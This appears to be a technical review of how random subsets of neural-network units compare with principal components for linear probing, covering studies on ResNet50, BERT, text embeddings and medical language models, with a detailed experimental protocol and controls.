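Other networks reach this ceiling with very few components. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) trained three kinds of simple classifier on the components of each block of a residual network. From the fifth block onwards, all three matched the network's accuracy with between one and ten components, and adding more changed nothing. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that three image classifiers kept their accuracy on 14 to 16 components that held 95 per cent of the variance. ResNet18's accuracy,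 for example, went from 86.84 to 86.80 per cent. These results show only that this classification task can do without most of the 512 dimensions, though the paper concludes that they are noise. New tasks may need more components than the one a network was trained for, so ResNet50's curves may flatten later than these.

Two years before the ResNet50 comparison, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) directly tested how well random subsets of units in the last hidden layer predict the whole layer. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, they used linear regression and weighted each unit's R² by its variance, which gives the fraction of the layer's variance that can be recovered from the subset. In networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, this fraction was close to 1 even for subsets much smaller than the layer.

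This happened at roughly the same subset sizes that were enough to classify nearly all the training pictures: about 50 of 512 units for the digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR100. The two CIFAR subsets are about 20 per cent of their layers. No set of k dimensions can recover more than all the variance, so inferring variance from accuracy would have been right for these networks.

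Beyond these sizes, the remaining prediction errors were almost uncorrelated between units, as they would be if each unit had independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call such subsets clones, because each is a noisy copy of the full layer. A clone must contain many more units than the layer's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie. Estimates of this dimension were 2, 12 and 14 for the three networks.

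The result was different on ImageNet, where Doimo and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with up to 8,192 units in the last hidden layer, four times the standard number. Even 4,096 random units were not enough to reconstruct all the relevant variation, and the prediction errors stayed correlated. They attribute this to training error. In their experiments, clones appeared only when the network had learned its training set perfectly and had been trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The widest ResNet50 still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training pictures.

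This counts against the idea that a random fifth of a layer's units in an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 contains nearly everything in the layer. It does not settle how random units compare with the top components, because a subset can miss a lot of variance and still capture almost as much as any k dimensions can. CIFAR10 pictures probably vary along fewer of ResNet50's directions than ImageNet photographs do, so a subset may recover more of their variance. An experimenter can settle the question for a given layer by plotting the variance recoverable from k random units and the variance explained by the top k components against k, using the same pictures for both.

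### Earlier comparisons of units and directions

Researchers had compared random units with chosen directions before, but under different conditions. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR10 from different random starting weights. For each layer, they kept enough principal components to explain 99 per cent of the variance, then found the directions along which the two networks' activations were most correlated.

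The first 25 of these directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units of a fully connected layer. Matching that accuracy took far more than 25 units, whether they were chosen at random or for having the highest activations. Raghu and colleagues also projected the layer onto its top 20 directions and then kept only the 100 units most important to those directions. Accuracy was lower than with the 20 directions alone, which suggests that each direction is spread over at least five units on average.

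Raghu and colleagues did not retrain the network after removing part of a layer, and neither did Doimo and colleagues, who tested 500 random subsets of each size. The later layers therefore kept the weights trained on the complete layer. This is a harder test than training a new probe, which fits new weights to the remaining units. A subset may contain all the information about a label and still fail because the old weights combine it badly. The SVCCA result is consistent with the early part of the ResNet50 curves, where random units lag, but it cannot show how many units a retrained probe would need.

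In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues studied BERT and XLNet, two transformer language models with 9,984 units each across all layers. They ranked the units with a trained classifier and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 97 per cent of the full performance. Ten BERT units were enough to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, while dividing sentences into phrases required 750.

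Because labels guided the selection, these numbers show that a small sufficient set exists, but not that most sets of that size would do. In another test, closer to random sampling, Dalvi and colleagues grouped units whose activations were strongly correlated and kept one random unit from each group, without using labels. They could remove 85 per cent of BERT's units and 92 per cent of XLNet's with no loss of average accuracy. The clustering keeps the chosen units from duplicating one another, so a uniform random draw of the same size could do worse.

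### A partial repeat on text embeddings

The closest later comparison is by Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*. They used gte-Qwen2, a language model adapted to turn a text into an embedding, a single vector of 3,584 numbers. They kept either random coordinates of this vector or its top principal components, but did not test the bottom components. The table gives scores out of 100, with random coordinates first and top components second.

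| Numbers kept | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.9 / 84.9 | 24.7 / 38.6 | 0.3 / 1.5 | 35.2 / 33.4 |
| 8 | 85.4 / 85.2 | 55.3 / 62.9 | 5.0 / 15.3 | 63.5 / 61.9 |
| 64 | 86.8 / 85.4 | 67.1 / 68.5 | 55.0 / 56.2 | 80.0 / 80.2 |
| 1,024 | 87.2 / 85.4 | 68.3 / 68.5 | 68.3 / 69.0 | 84.6 / 85.2 |
| All 3,584 | 87.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 84.8 |

The ResNet50 pattern also appears in clustering and retrieval. Random coordinates perform much worse when there are few of them, but nearly catch up by 64 coordinates, or 1.8 per cent of the vector. These tasks compare the embeddings directly, without a probe, so the numbers are not strictly comparable with those from ResNet50.

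Only classification used a trained probe, and there the random coordinates overtook the top components once each set contained eight numbers. The top components then levelled off almost two points below the full embedding, even when 1,024 were kept. Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that PCA distorts geometric structure that classification needs. However, PCA only rotates the embedding until the experimenter discards components, and a rotation does not change what a linear probe can do. Either some of the label information lies in the lower components, as in example C, or a detail of the fitting limited the probe's performance. Testing the bottom components would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

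Tsukagoshi and Sasano also used one fixed set of random coordinates for each task evaluation, so we can't tell from the scores how much results vary between draws. They checked whether the order of the coordinates mattered, as it would after Matryoshka training, and found that the first k coordinates scored about the same as random ones except at very small k.

In a related test on images, *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) divided the features in a trained network's intermediate layers into bands, each a separate subspace, and found that many of the bands could predict the task. Bands computed from the raw pixels were redundant in the same way. Part of the redundancy in a trained layer may therefore come from the images, and the network does not remove it.

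## How to run the comparison

### The layer and the examples

An experimenter first has to decide which numbers to treat as the layer's units. The choice is simple for the penultimate layer of an image classifier, which gives one vector per picture. Earlier layers give a vector for every position in the picture. The first group of blocks in ResNet50, for example, outputs 256 channels at 56 × 56 positions, or 802,816 numbers. Averaging each channel over the positions leaves 256 units. If every number counted as a unit, random subsets could do well simply because neighbouring positions in a picture are alike.

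Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's dictionary form and its grammatical inflection. Models may split a word into several pieces, and the probes used the residual stream at the last piece. The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Probes on the output of the attention components did worse, with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 accuracy on dictionary forms in the middle layers, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the residual stream. A result for the residual stream may therefore not hold for the attention output, even at the same layer.

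The first step is to split the examples into training, validation and test sets. If a word, patient or photograph appears more than once, all the examples of it should go in the same set, or the probe can score well by recognising them. The experimenter should also use the validation set to choose the layer and position, because picking the neatest of many test curves will overstate the effect.

### Fitting the components

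Centring subtracts each unit's training-set average from its activations in the training, validation and test sets. Many layers output only zero or positive numbers, so without centring the first principal component would mostly point towards the average activation. Centring matters less for the probe because, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen point out in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), fitting a probe with an unpenalised constant is equivalent to centring the data first.

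Whether to divide each unit by its standard deviation before PCA matters more. If two units have a correlation of 0.9 but variances of 1 and 100, the first component of the raw activations gives them weights of about 0.09 and 0.996, so it is almost a copy of the second unit. After standardisation, it weights them equally. The choice can change the leading components entirely in some language models, because they have units with enormous activations. Li and Subramani measured activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Raw activations are the better default because the next layer receives them at that size, but a standardised run is an easy check.

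The PCA should use only training inputs. PCA ignores labels, but including the test inputs would still fit the projection to the examples used to evaluate the probe. The training inputs can come from the task itself or from a general collection, such as ImageNet photographs for ResNet50.

The data used to compute the principal components affects their order. If a share p of the inputs belongs to a class whose average lies a distance Δ from the average of the rest, the difference adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. A class that makes up half of the task data adds 0.25Δ². If the same class makes up 1 per cent of the general data, it adds only about 0.01Δ², and the direction may drop far down the order. With components from task data, the comparison tests whether the label is among the main differences between the task's own inputs. Using general data makes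 the test stricter for most narrow tasks, because the label must then be among the main differences across everything the network processes.

### Too few inputs for the PCA

Centred activations sum to zero across the inputs, so PCA on n inputs finds at most n − 1 components with non-zero variance. With the 1,020 training pictures of Flowers, at least 1,029 of the ResNet50 layer's 2,048 components therefore have zero variance.

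A bottom-k probe trained on those pictures then receives only zeros for every k up to 1,029, so its accuracy stays at chance, about 1 per cent with 102 classes. The flat curve looks just like that of a layer whose low-variance directions contain no information. Test pictures do vary along the empty directions, but the probe could not learn from the training pictures how that variation relates to the classes.

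It is unclear whether this happened in the ResNet50 study. Neither the 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues nor Nanda's thesis, *Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024), identifies the data used to fit the PCA, so anyone repeating the Flowers comparison should first check the code released with the paper. Random flips, rotations and colour changes to the training pictures may have reduced the problem, because the altered copies vary a little along directions in which the originals don't vary at all. The other three tasks have more training pictures than the layer has units.

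Using more inputs than units removes the empty components, but the eigenvalues are still distorted. If a layer had 2,048 independent, normally distributed units, each with variance 1, the true variance would be 1 in every direction. PCA on the 3,680 pictures in the Pets training set would nevertheless return eigenvalues from about 0.06 to 3.05. With CIFAR10's 50,000 examples, the range would be 0.64 to 1.45. Remeasuring the variance along each component on held-out inputs shows how much of the ordering is real.

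### Subset sizes and random draws

Nine directions suffice for a ten-class probe, but they are only 0.4 per cent of a 2,048-unit layer, too few to see on a linear axis. Doubling k from 1 to 2,048 covers the range with twelve values and shows the early part of the curves clearly.

The bottom-k curve needs extra points near k = 2,048, because its whole rise may fall between 1,024 and 2,048. Setting k to 2,047, 2,046, 2,044 and so on removes the top 1, 2, 4 or more components and keeps the rest. The top-k curve shows whether the leading components are sufficient for the task, and these extra points show whether they are necessary, since a layer's leading components can be sufficient without being necessary.

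A convenient way to choose the random units is to shuffle all the units and take the first 1, 2, 4 and so on. Each shuffle gives a complete curve, which shows how many units are needed to reach, say, 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy. If one subset in twenty fails, 59 shuffles are needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The plot should show the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles and the worst result. The standard error of the mean is a poor substitute because it shrinks as the number of shuffles grows, even if the subsets differ widely.

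Sixty shuffles at twelve sizes come to 720 probes, which is affordable if each has a direct solution. Li and Subramani used a ridge-penalised linear regression on labels coded as zeros and ones, with one column per class. Its weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where Y holds the coded labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experimenter can compute XᵀX and XᵀY once for the whole layer. The probe for any subset then needs only the matching rows and columns.

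### How a ridge penalty treats low-variance directions

In principal-component coordinates, XᵀX is diagonal, so the ridge problem splits into a separate problem for each component. Take a component with variance σ² whose covariance with the target is c. Emneby and colleagues derive its weight as

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the weight on a component of variance σ² would be c/σ². The penalty multiplies that weight by σ²/(σ² + λ/n). When λ/n is 0.01, a component of variance 1 keeps 99 per cent of its weight, one of variance 0.01 keeps half, and one of variance 0.0001 keeps 1 per cent.

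Penalties large enough to matter occur in practice. Emneby and colleagues trained probes on 8,000 prompts to read a person's birth year from the language model Llama-2-7B. They judged each penalty by how well the resulting probe's direction controlled the model's answer, and λ = 10,000 did best of those they tried. λ/n is then 1.25, so a component of variance 0.02 would keep less than 2 per cent of its weight. For a comparison of what is decodable, validation accuracy is the appropriate criterion for choosing the penalty.

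Shrinkage can reduce accuracy when it is uneven. If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the order of the class scores hardly changes, so the predictions hardly change either. But suppose that a bottom-k set contains variances from 0.00001 to 0.001, and that the label depends mainly on the directions with the smallest variance. With λ/n at 0.0001, those directions keep 9 per cent of their weight while the ones with the largest variance keep 91 per cent, so the probe relies too heavily on directions that matter less for the label.

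Tuning the penalty λ separately for each condition and each k corrects for the overall scale of the inputs, because making every input ten times smaller has the same effect as making λ a hundred times larger. A single λ for all conditions would favour the top components. But separate tuning cannot correct for unequal variances among the inputs within one set.

### How gradient descent treats them

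Gradient descent has a similar bias even without a penalty. If the loss is half the mean squared error, each update moves the weight on a component by a fraction ησ² of the remaining distance to its best value, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the component's variance. A weight that starts at zero covers about 1 − e^(−ησ²t) of the distance in t updates, so a component with a hundredth of the variance needs about a hundred times as many updates to cover the same fraction.

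The ResNet50 probes used stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each batch of 256 pictures. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the training set), with a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 10 epochs. Momentum of 0.9 carried part of each update into the next, which makes the steps about ten times as large in the long run. Weight decay of 0.0001 serves as λ/n.

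CIFAR10 has 196 batches per epoch. Adding up the learning rates over all the updates gives about 218, and momentum raises this to roughly T = 2,170. Most of it comes from the first 10 epochs, so the later ones do little for slow directions. Flowers has only four batches per epoch, and T is about 36. Under the squared-loss approximation, the fraction of the unpenalised weight that a component reaches is

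σ²/(σ² + 0.0001) × (1 − e^(−T(σ² + 0.0001)))

| Variance of the component | Limit set by weight decay | Reached after 50 epochs, CIFAR10 | Reached after 50 epochs, Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | about 100% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 83% | 4% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 0.00001 | 9% | 2% | 0.04% |

So the probe learns less than a fifth of the weight for a component of variance 0.0001 on CIFAR10, and almost none of it on Flowers. Probes usually start from small random weights, which on Flowers could easily be larger than the weight learned for such a component. A softmax probe would probably learn even more slowly, because the curvature of its loss along a component is p(1 − p)σ², where p is the probability the probe assigns to a class. With ten equally likely classes, p(1 − p) is only 0.09.

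Nanda and colleagues do not report rescaling the components, so these settings may account for part of the poor bottom-k accuracy. The size of that part depends on the eigenvalues. If most of the trailing components have variances above 0.01, the CIFAR10 curve is almost unaffected, but accuracy on Flowers would still fall.

Very large variances instead make training diverge. With a squared loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, this happens along any component whose variance exceeds 38. The top component in Emneby and colleagues' Llama-2-7B data has a variance of 25,570. The learning rate would have to be nearly 700 times smaller, which would slow learning in every other direction by the same factor. Solving the ridge regression directly avoids both problems, although the penalty still introduces bias.

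### Raw and whitened runs side by side

Whitening divides each component's coordinates by their standard deviation, so that every component has variance 1. A ridge penalty then shrinks all the weights by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ/n), and gradient descent learns them all at the same rate. An unpenalised probe trained to convergence would make the same predictions on raw and whitened components. Any gap between the two results therefore comes from the penalty or the training, not from the information in the components.

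The raw and whitened runs are most useful together. If the bottom-k score is low on raw components and high on whitened ones, the trailing components contain label information at a scale too small for an ordinary probe to use. If both scores are low, the trailing components probably contain little that a linear probe can extract, provided there are enough examples. Whitening can lower the score for the top components. A ridge penalty on raw components suppresses the low-variance directions, which helps when they contain mostly noise, and whitening removes this effect.

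Whitening a badly estimated component amplifies its errors. In the earlier case of 3,680 examples and 2,048 identical units, the last component has a variance of about 0.06 in the training data but 1 in new data. After whitening, its coordinates on test inputs have a variance of about 16 instead of 1, which magnifies the effect of any error in its weight. Eigenvalues below a ten-millionth of the largest may also be pure rounding error, because single-precision numbers carry about seven digits. Computing the PCA in double precision and dropping components below a stated threshold avoids this problem. Some experimenters instead divide by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant. This restores some of the shrinkage, so they need to report ε.

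Random units need the same treatment, which means running PCA within each subset and whitening the resulting k components. Standardising each unit is not enough, because strongly correlated units still have combinations with little variance.

A further run isolates the effect of scale. The experimenter takes k random units, runs PCA on them, rescales the resulting components to match the variances of the layer's bottom k components, and trains the probe as before. If accuracy falls to that of the bottom-k probe, scale alone is enough to produce the low score. If accuracy does not fall, the bottom components must lack something that the random units have.

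### Controls for the probe

Shuffling the labels among the training examples is the simplest control. Accuracy on the untouched test set should drop to chance, and if it doesn't, something has leaked between the splits. Training accuracy on the shuffled labels shows how much the probe can memorise. With 1,020 examples in general position, a linear probe on 509 inputs can perfectly separate half of all possible two-class labellings.

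Shuffling breaks every link between inputs and labels, so it cannot detect a probe that recognises particular items and remembers their labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task for this, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

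On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on identifying parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity, or difference, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than one on its second layer but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

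The same reversal could occur between random units and leading components if one of them preserves more of each word's identity. A probe with more inputs can also memorise more, so control accuracy should be plotted against k as well. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, its control accuracy fell to 64.0 per cent, while its part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 97.0 per cent. Ten directions were therefore nearly enough to distinguish 45 tags. But the probe used the labels to find those directions, so the top ten principal components, which are chosen without labels, might do much worse.

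*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks look nothing like language because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest code for the labels given the activations, and reports that this measure needs no tuning against a control task.

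Low selectivity is also hard to interpret when the word almost determines the real label. Li and Subramani found selectivity near zero for dictionary forms, even in early layers where accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0. But "walked" nearly always has the dictionary form "walk", so a probe can do both the real task and the control by recognising the word. For inflection, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

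A good control therefore includes the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, so that a probe could solve it only by working out the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they had picked up more than position. The control probes used the penalty chosen for the real probe, which kept their capacity to memorise comparable.

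### Controls for the network and the choice of directions

A copy of the network with random weights shows how much of the pattern comes from the inputs and the architecture, since labels can often be decoded from such networks too. The copy needs its own PCA. If its three curves have the same shape as the trained network's, training did not create the pattern.

Selecting units using the training labels, for instance by the size of their probe weights, gives an estimate of how well a probe can do with the best k units. If random subsets of k units do nearly as well, no small group is especially informative. A large gap means that some units matter much more than others, even if random subsets do well on average.

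Replacing units with random directions tests whether the individual units matter. The experimenter rotates the layer's activations by multiplying them by a random orthogonal matrix, then keeps k of the new coordinates. Nanda's thesis describes a similar test that uses a random matrix of normally distributed numbers. In that test, probes on random units did much better than probes on the same number of random projections, for both the standard and the adversarially trained ResNet50.

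This rules out that any k directions would do as well as k units. A few noisy units could cause the difference. In the version of example A with ten extra units of variance 100, twenty random directions give an R² of only a little over 0.9, against about 0.95 for twenty random units. Every random direction includes some of the noise from those ten units, while most individual units have none of it. The scale of the random matrix may also have contributed, because all the probes used the same learning rates and weight decay.

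### A short protocol

For a layer of about 2,000 units, the following is enough for most purposes.

1. Fix the layer and position, and split the examples with all copies of an item in one set.
2. Fit the means and the PCA on at least 20,000 training inputs, from general data if the task has too few. Record the variance of each component on held-out task inputs.
3. Draw 60 shuffles of the units. Double k from 1 to the full layer, and for the bottom components also remove the top 1, 2, 4 and so on.
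4. Fit ridge probes by the direct formula. For each condition and each k, choose λ/n on the validation set from powers of ten between a millionth and a hundred times the average variance of the inputs. Widen the range if the best value lies at its edge.
5. Repeat with whitened inputs for all three conditions, and with random subsets rescaled to the bottom components' variances.
6. Run the shuffled labels, a control task that copies the likeliest shortcut, the untrained network and the random rotation at a few values of k.
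7. Score everything once on the test set. Plot accuracy on a logarithmic axis, with the variance recovered by random units and explained by top components underneath.

### A checklist for published curves

| Feature of the plot or method | Possible explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw curves for units and components do not meet at the full layer | The probes differed in training or tuning | Penalties and learning rates for each condition |
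| Bottom-k accuracy stays exactly at chance, then rises | The PCA had fewer inputs than the layer has units | Number and source of the PCA inputs |
| Bottom-k accuracy is low, with only raw components tested | The information is absent, or the probe neglected it because of its scale | A whitened run and the eigenvalues |
| Accuracy falls as k grows | The probe is overfitting | Training scores and the range of penalties |
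| Random units have very small error bars | The draws agree, or the bars are standard errors of the mean | Number of draws, and the worst one |
| All the curves are already flat at the first plotted point | The grid starts too high | Results for k below 20 |
| Top-k components do well on a task with balanced classes | The class differences themselves supplied much of the variance | Components fitted on general data |
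| High accuracy at every k on a task with recurring items | The probe memorised the items | Selectivity at each k, and how the data were split |

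## Telling a distributed code from one carried by a few units

Random units can match the leading components even when most of the layer is useless for the task. Suppose that 50 of a layer's 2,048 units each hold the whole answer and the other 1,998 hold none of it. A random tenth of the layer misses all 50 only about once in 200 draws, so the accuracy curve for random subsets is already high and steady at that size. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the information is spread throughout the layer.

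### Three tests

The easiest test is to compare random draws of the same size. Their results vary widely if one unit carries the information and only a little if all the units share it. But the test weakens quickly as the draws get larger. If ten units carry the information, a random tenth of the layer misses them all 35 per cent of the time, a random fifth 11 per cent of the time, and a random half about 0.1 per cent of the time. So the small error bars that Nanda and colleagues found at a fifth of the layer rule out two or three carriers but not a few dozen.

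We can close this gap by comparing random units with the same number of units selected for how well each one predicts the label on the training data. In the layer with 50 carriers, one selected unit would do at least as well as 200 random ones. In example A, selection gains nothing because the units are interchangeable. A small lead for the selected units is harder to interpret, because ranking units one at a time can fill the set with near copies of the best one. Such ranking also works badly in a layer like example C, where each unit is almost useless alone.

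The random rotation from the previous section tests whether units are a meaningful way to divide up the layer, which neither comparison does. If the curve stays the same after the rotation, a unit is no more informative than an arbitrary mixture of units.

### Selected and random units in medical question answering

Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected units with random ones in their study of wrong medical answers. They tested three language models adapted to medicine (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered about 21,000 questions from two medical exam collections, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and from two parts of PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. The units were the 11,008 or 14,336 neurons inside one feed-forward block, recorded as the model was about to answer. They ranked each unit by the AUROC it achieved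 alone.

Selected units did better mainly when fewer than about 50 were used. The two curves converged near 300 units, which is 2 to 3 per cent of the layer. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing.

| Model | Selected units | 500 random units | Whole layer | First component only | Dataset's error rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.719 |
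| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.791 | 0.667 |

Ranking units by activation and by the size of their contribution to the block's output gives further evidence that no particular units matter. The two top-50 lists shared one unit for BioMistral and Meditron, two for PMC-LLaMA and four for Llama-3.1, yet the best probes on the two measures differed in score by less than 0.006.

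A sparse probe, whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, kept between 1,619 and 3,806 units. Vankadaru and colleagues treat this count as an estimate of how many units the task needs. The estimate is probably far too high, since 500 random units scored within about 0.01 of the sparse probe in every model. The number of units a sparse probe keeps depends on the strength of its penalty as well as on the layer.

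The signal also looks compressed. The first principal component accounted for 48 to 77 per cent of the variance, and on its own it came close to the best probe in three of the four models. Additional linear directions are enough to explain the reported gaps between them, which Vankadaru and colleagues call a "non-linearity premium". Their linear probe on the contribution measure beat the first component by the same amounts, to within 0.0001.

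However, much of this signal may simply reflect the type of question. Meditron got 71 and 74 per cent of the questions in the two exam collections wrong, but only 5 per cent of the automatically generated PubMedQA questions. The main probes were trained on all the collections together, so identifying a question's collection was enough to predict errors fairly well. The last column of the table, calculated from the published error counts, shows the score from ranking every answer by its dataset's error rate and ignoring the activations. For PMC-LLaMA this rule scores 0.758, against 0.767 for the selected units.

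Probes trained and tested within one exam collection could not use this shortcut, and for Meditron they scored only 0.612 and 0.582. Llama-3.1's probes scored 0.859 and 0.785 within the two collections, and a probe trained on either one scored at least 0.76 on the other. So Llama-3.1's random units probably carry information about errors. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the convergence may mostly show that any few hundred units can be used to identify what kind of question the model is reading. Repeating the curves within a single collection would settle this.

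Vankadaru and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations improved the answers. Intervening on selected units moved the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random units. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger interventions did not make correct answers more likely, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit, although a few had fewer than 50 wrong answers. We would expect this result from a redundant code, because the untouched units still carry the signal. We would also expect it if the probe mostly detects the type of question, since altering that information gives the model no medical knowledge.

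These results need not conflict with an earlier study, cited by Vankadaru and colleagues, in which fewer than 0.1 per cent of feed-forward neurons were enough to predict hallucination. In a model of BioMistral's size, which has 32 layers of 14,336 such neurons, 0.1 per cent is about 460, and finding a few hundred that work does not show that the others would fail.

### Text embeddings with half their coordinates removed

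In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of random subsets on language. They removed random coordinates from the embeddings of six text encoders, in ten separate draws, and tested the reduced embeddings on 14 retrieval and 12 classification tasks. Results varied little between draws. They report that removing half the coordinates lowers scores by less than 10 per cent. This holds for the average scores of five encoders on both kinds of task. The sixth, Contriever, kept 95.4 per cent of its classification score but only 87.3 per cent of its retrieval score.

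Takeshita and colleagues tested three possible explanations. One is anisotropy, meaning the embeddings point in similar directions and leave much of the space empty. Another is correlation between coordinates, which would let the remaining coordinates substitute for those removed. To test both, they trained two encoders further, saved copies along the way, and checked whether copies with less anisotropy or correlation lost more performance when half their coordinates were removed. For the encoder built on the language model T5, the share of performance retained had correlations of 0.36 and −0.47 with two measures of anisotropy, and 0.45 with the average correlation between coordinates. They concluded that neither property explains the result.

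This seems too strong. All three correlations have the sign that the redundancy explanation predicts (the −0.47 belongs to a measure that rises as anisotropy falls). The average correlation between coordinates also stayed between about 0.09 and 0.1, so the experiment hardly varied the supposed cause.

Even a small average correlation, such as 0.09, can also leave a layer with many units highly redundant. If d units have equal variances and the mean square of their correlations is r², the participation ratio is d/(1 + (d − 1)r²). The mean square is at least the square of the mean, so with 768 units and an average correlation of 0.09, the ratio is at most about 107.

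Tsukagoshi and Sasano did find a link between redundancy and robustness, using a much wider range of anisotropy. They gave gte-Qwen2 the same Wikipedia texts with different task instructions. The embeddings had an intrinsic dimension of about 22 with classification instructions, about 11 with clustering instructions, and between 32 and 38 with retrieval and similarity instructions. Retrieval and similarity instructions also gave isotropy scores more than ten times as high (isotropy is the opposite of anisotropy). Classification and clustering tolerated the loss of coordinates better, but those tasks may be easier to do with few coordinates. Testing every instruction on every task would be more convincing.

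The third explanation Takeshita and colleagues tested was that performance depends mostly on a few outlier coordinates with extreme values. Each encoder had between 1 and 32 of these. Removing them had almost the same effect as removing an equal number of other coordinates, except in E5-Mistral, where it raised the retrieval score from 0.626 to 0.651. This fits a distributed code, though the test only covered coordinates with extreme values.

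### Whether harmful coordinates explain the robustness

Takeshita and colleagues proposed instead that many coordinates make embeddings worse. They removed one coordinate at a time and measured the average score. For E5-large on classification, the score rose for 430 of the 1,024 coordinates removed this way and fell for the other 594. A random half of the coordinates would then include both harmful and helpful ones, and their effects would largely cancel.

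These effects are tiny, with scores for all 1,024 removals between about 0.7140 and 0.7146. If each of the twelve classification tasks had 5,000 test texts, a change of 0.0001 in the average would be six texts out of 60,000. Replacing the test texts with similar ones could easily reverse the sign of the effect for many coordinates.

Redundancy alone produces changes of this size. In example A, where no unit is harmful, removing one of the 100 units lowers R² from 0.9901 to 0.9900, and removing half of them lowers it only to 0.980. On a finite test set, removing some units would still appear to help.

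Takeshita and colleagues also report that, in MPNet, more than 20 per cent of the coordinates were harmful on five of the thirteen retrieval datasets. Chance alone could produce this. If each coordinate had an independent 40 per cent chance of looking harmful on each dataset, 22 per cent of them would look harmful on exactly five.

They also removed all the harmful coordinates together, which improved retrieval for Sentence-T5 and slowed the decline for Contriever. This is better evidence because it tests combinations. But they had chosen those coordinates by their effect on retrieval scores, and a fair test would choose them on some datasets and measure the result on others. Some coordinates may well be harmful, particularly in E5-Mistral, where a few had much larger effects. But differences in the fourth decimal place are not enough to show that 430 of them are harmful, or that this is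 why random removal lowers retrieval scores so little.

### Why retrieval and classification tolerate sampling

Retrieval compares a query's embedding with each document's by their cosine, usually without training a probe. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine is the dot product, a sum of d products aᵢbᵢ. A random set S of k coordinates gives an estimate of that sum:

a·b ≈ (d/k) × Σ aᵢbᵢ over the coordinates i in S

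If no small group of coordinates dominates, a score computed from k of the d coordinates has a standard error of about √((1 − k/d)/k). With 1,024 coordinates in total, the error is 0.03 for a subset of 512 and 0.09 for a subset of 102. Ranking depends on the difference between two documents' scores, and the errors partly cancel when the documents are similar. Two documents with a cosine of 0.8 to each other lie 0.63 apart, so the error in the difference between their scores is about 0.02 with 512 coordinates and 0.06 with 102. Removing half the coordinates therefore preserves the order of documents that clearly differ in relevance, but not of those with nearly equal scores.

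This argument holds even if the coordinates are uncorrelated. If they were independent and had equal variances, half of them would recover exactly half the variance, but the estimated cosines would still be accurate to about 0.03. Good retrieval from random coordinates therefore shows that no small group of coordinates dominates the similarities, but not that the layer has low rank or that the kept coordinates could reconstruct the dropped ones.

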